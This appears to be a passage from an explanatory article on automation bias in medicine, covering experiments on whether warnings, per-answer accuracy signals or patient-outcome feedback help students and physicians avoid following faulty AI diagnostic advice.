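The trial also cannot show whether the warning changes how students respond to wrong advice in particular, because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Students also rarely changed their diagnosis, so the warning had little room to reduce switching. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already had little trust in ChatGPT. Having to choose a diagnosis first may also have made them more resistant to its advice. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those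 who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not see it (P = 0.059), so the warning may have prompted a little more thought.

Urging people to distrust an AI did not improve their performance and tended to harm it in two experiments by Peters and Scharlau, reported by TRR 318, a research programme at Paderborn University. Participants classified images with advice from an AI that got worse over time.

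Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have weak and mixed effects, and that information about where an AI tends to fail is more promising. They cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people rely on it more appropriately in three tasks. Such descriptions give people a reason to doubt some answers more than others, which a general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not.

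A warning can also concern a single answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training each diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

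That difference combines the cases with right and wrong advice, so the score could have risen because red lights helped physicians avoid errors or because green lights encouraged them to accept good advice. The lights also depend on the other LLMs detecting the mistake. Those LLMs may detect an error planted by a researcher more easily than one that all LLMs tend to make, and a green light beside "kidney stone" could be worse than no light.

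### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors might also learn to distrust a faulty AI by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

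The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end of each experiment, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

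| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, high sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, high sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high" label and thought it worked better for them. In the first experiment, they also rated the AI's reliability after the last patient, averaging 3.65 out of 5. They didn't rate it at the start, so we can't tell whether their experience had lowered the rating.

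Following the labels produced evidence that seemed to support them. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "low" patients, only because more of the "high" patients got the drug. A physician who compared those totals would conclude that the AI was right. About 13 of the "low" patients did not get the drug, and six or seven more of them would have recovered if they had.

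To expose the labels, a physician had to compare only the patients who got the drug, about 27 of one type and 17 of the other. The standard error of the difference between their recovery rates is

*√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 26.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 16.7) ≈ 0.14*

or 14 points. Even a perfect statistician could not have ruled out a real difference of 20 points, which is about the size of the gap between the physicians' two ratings.

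The physicians' belief in the useless drug is harder to excuse. If 70% of patients recover without a drug, it can raise recovery by at most 30 points, yet the physicians rated this one at 67.6 for "high" patients. Perhaps they reported the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70%, and ignored the untreated patients, who recovered at the same rate.

Feedback did not remove the influence of the labels in these experiments, but it may have reduced it. Every physician saw the outcomes, so there was no group without feedback for comparison. The labels were also never informative, so the results can't show whether feedback reduces acceptance of wrong advice specifically. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may have been reasonable to trust the classification, since the disease was unfamiliar and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. The problem may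 not be specific to AI, because lay people in their earlier study made the same mistakes with labels that were not explicitly attributed to an AI.

The students in the spacecraft simulation could learn from a single failure because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. In the drug experiments, one patient's outcome could not show that a label was wrong, since some patients of each type recovered and others did not. Experience in a clinic is often even less informative, because doctors may never learn the outcome. If the emergency doctor sends the man with the aneurysm home, he may collapse that night and go to a different hospital, and she may remember the case as a kidney stone that she and the LLM diagnosed correctly.
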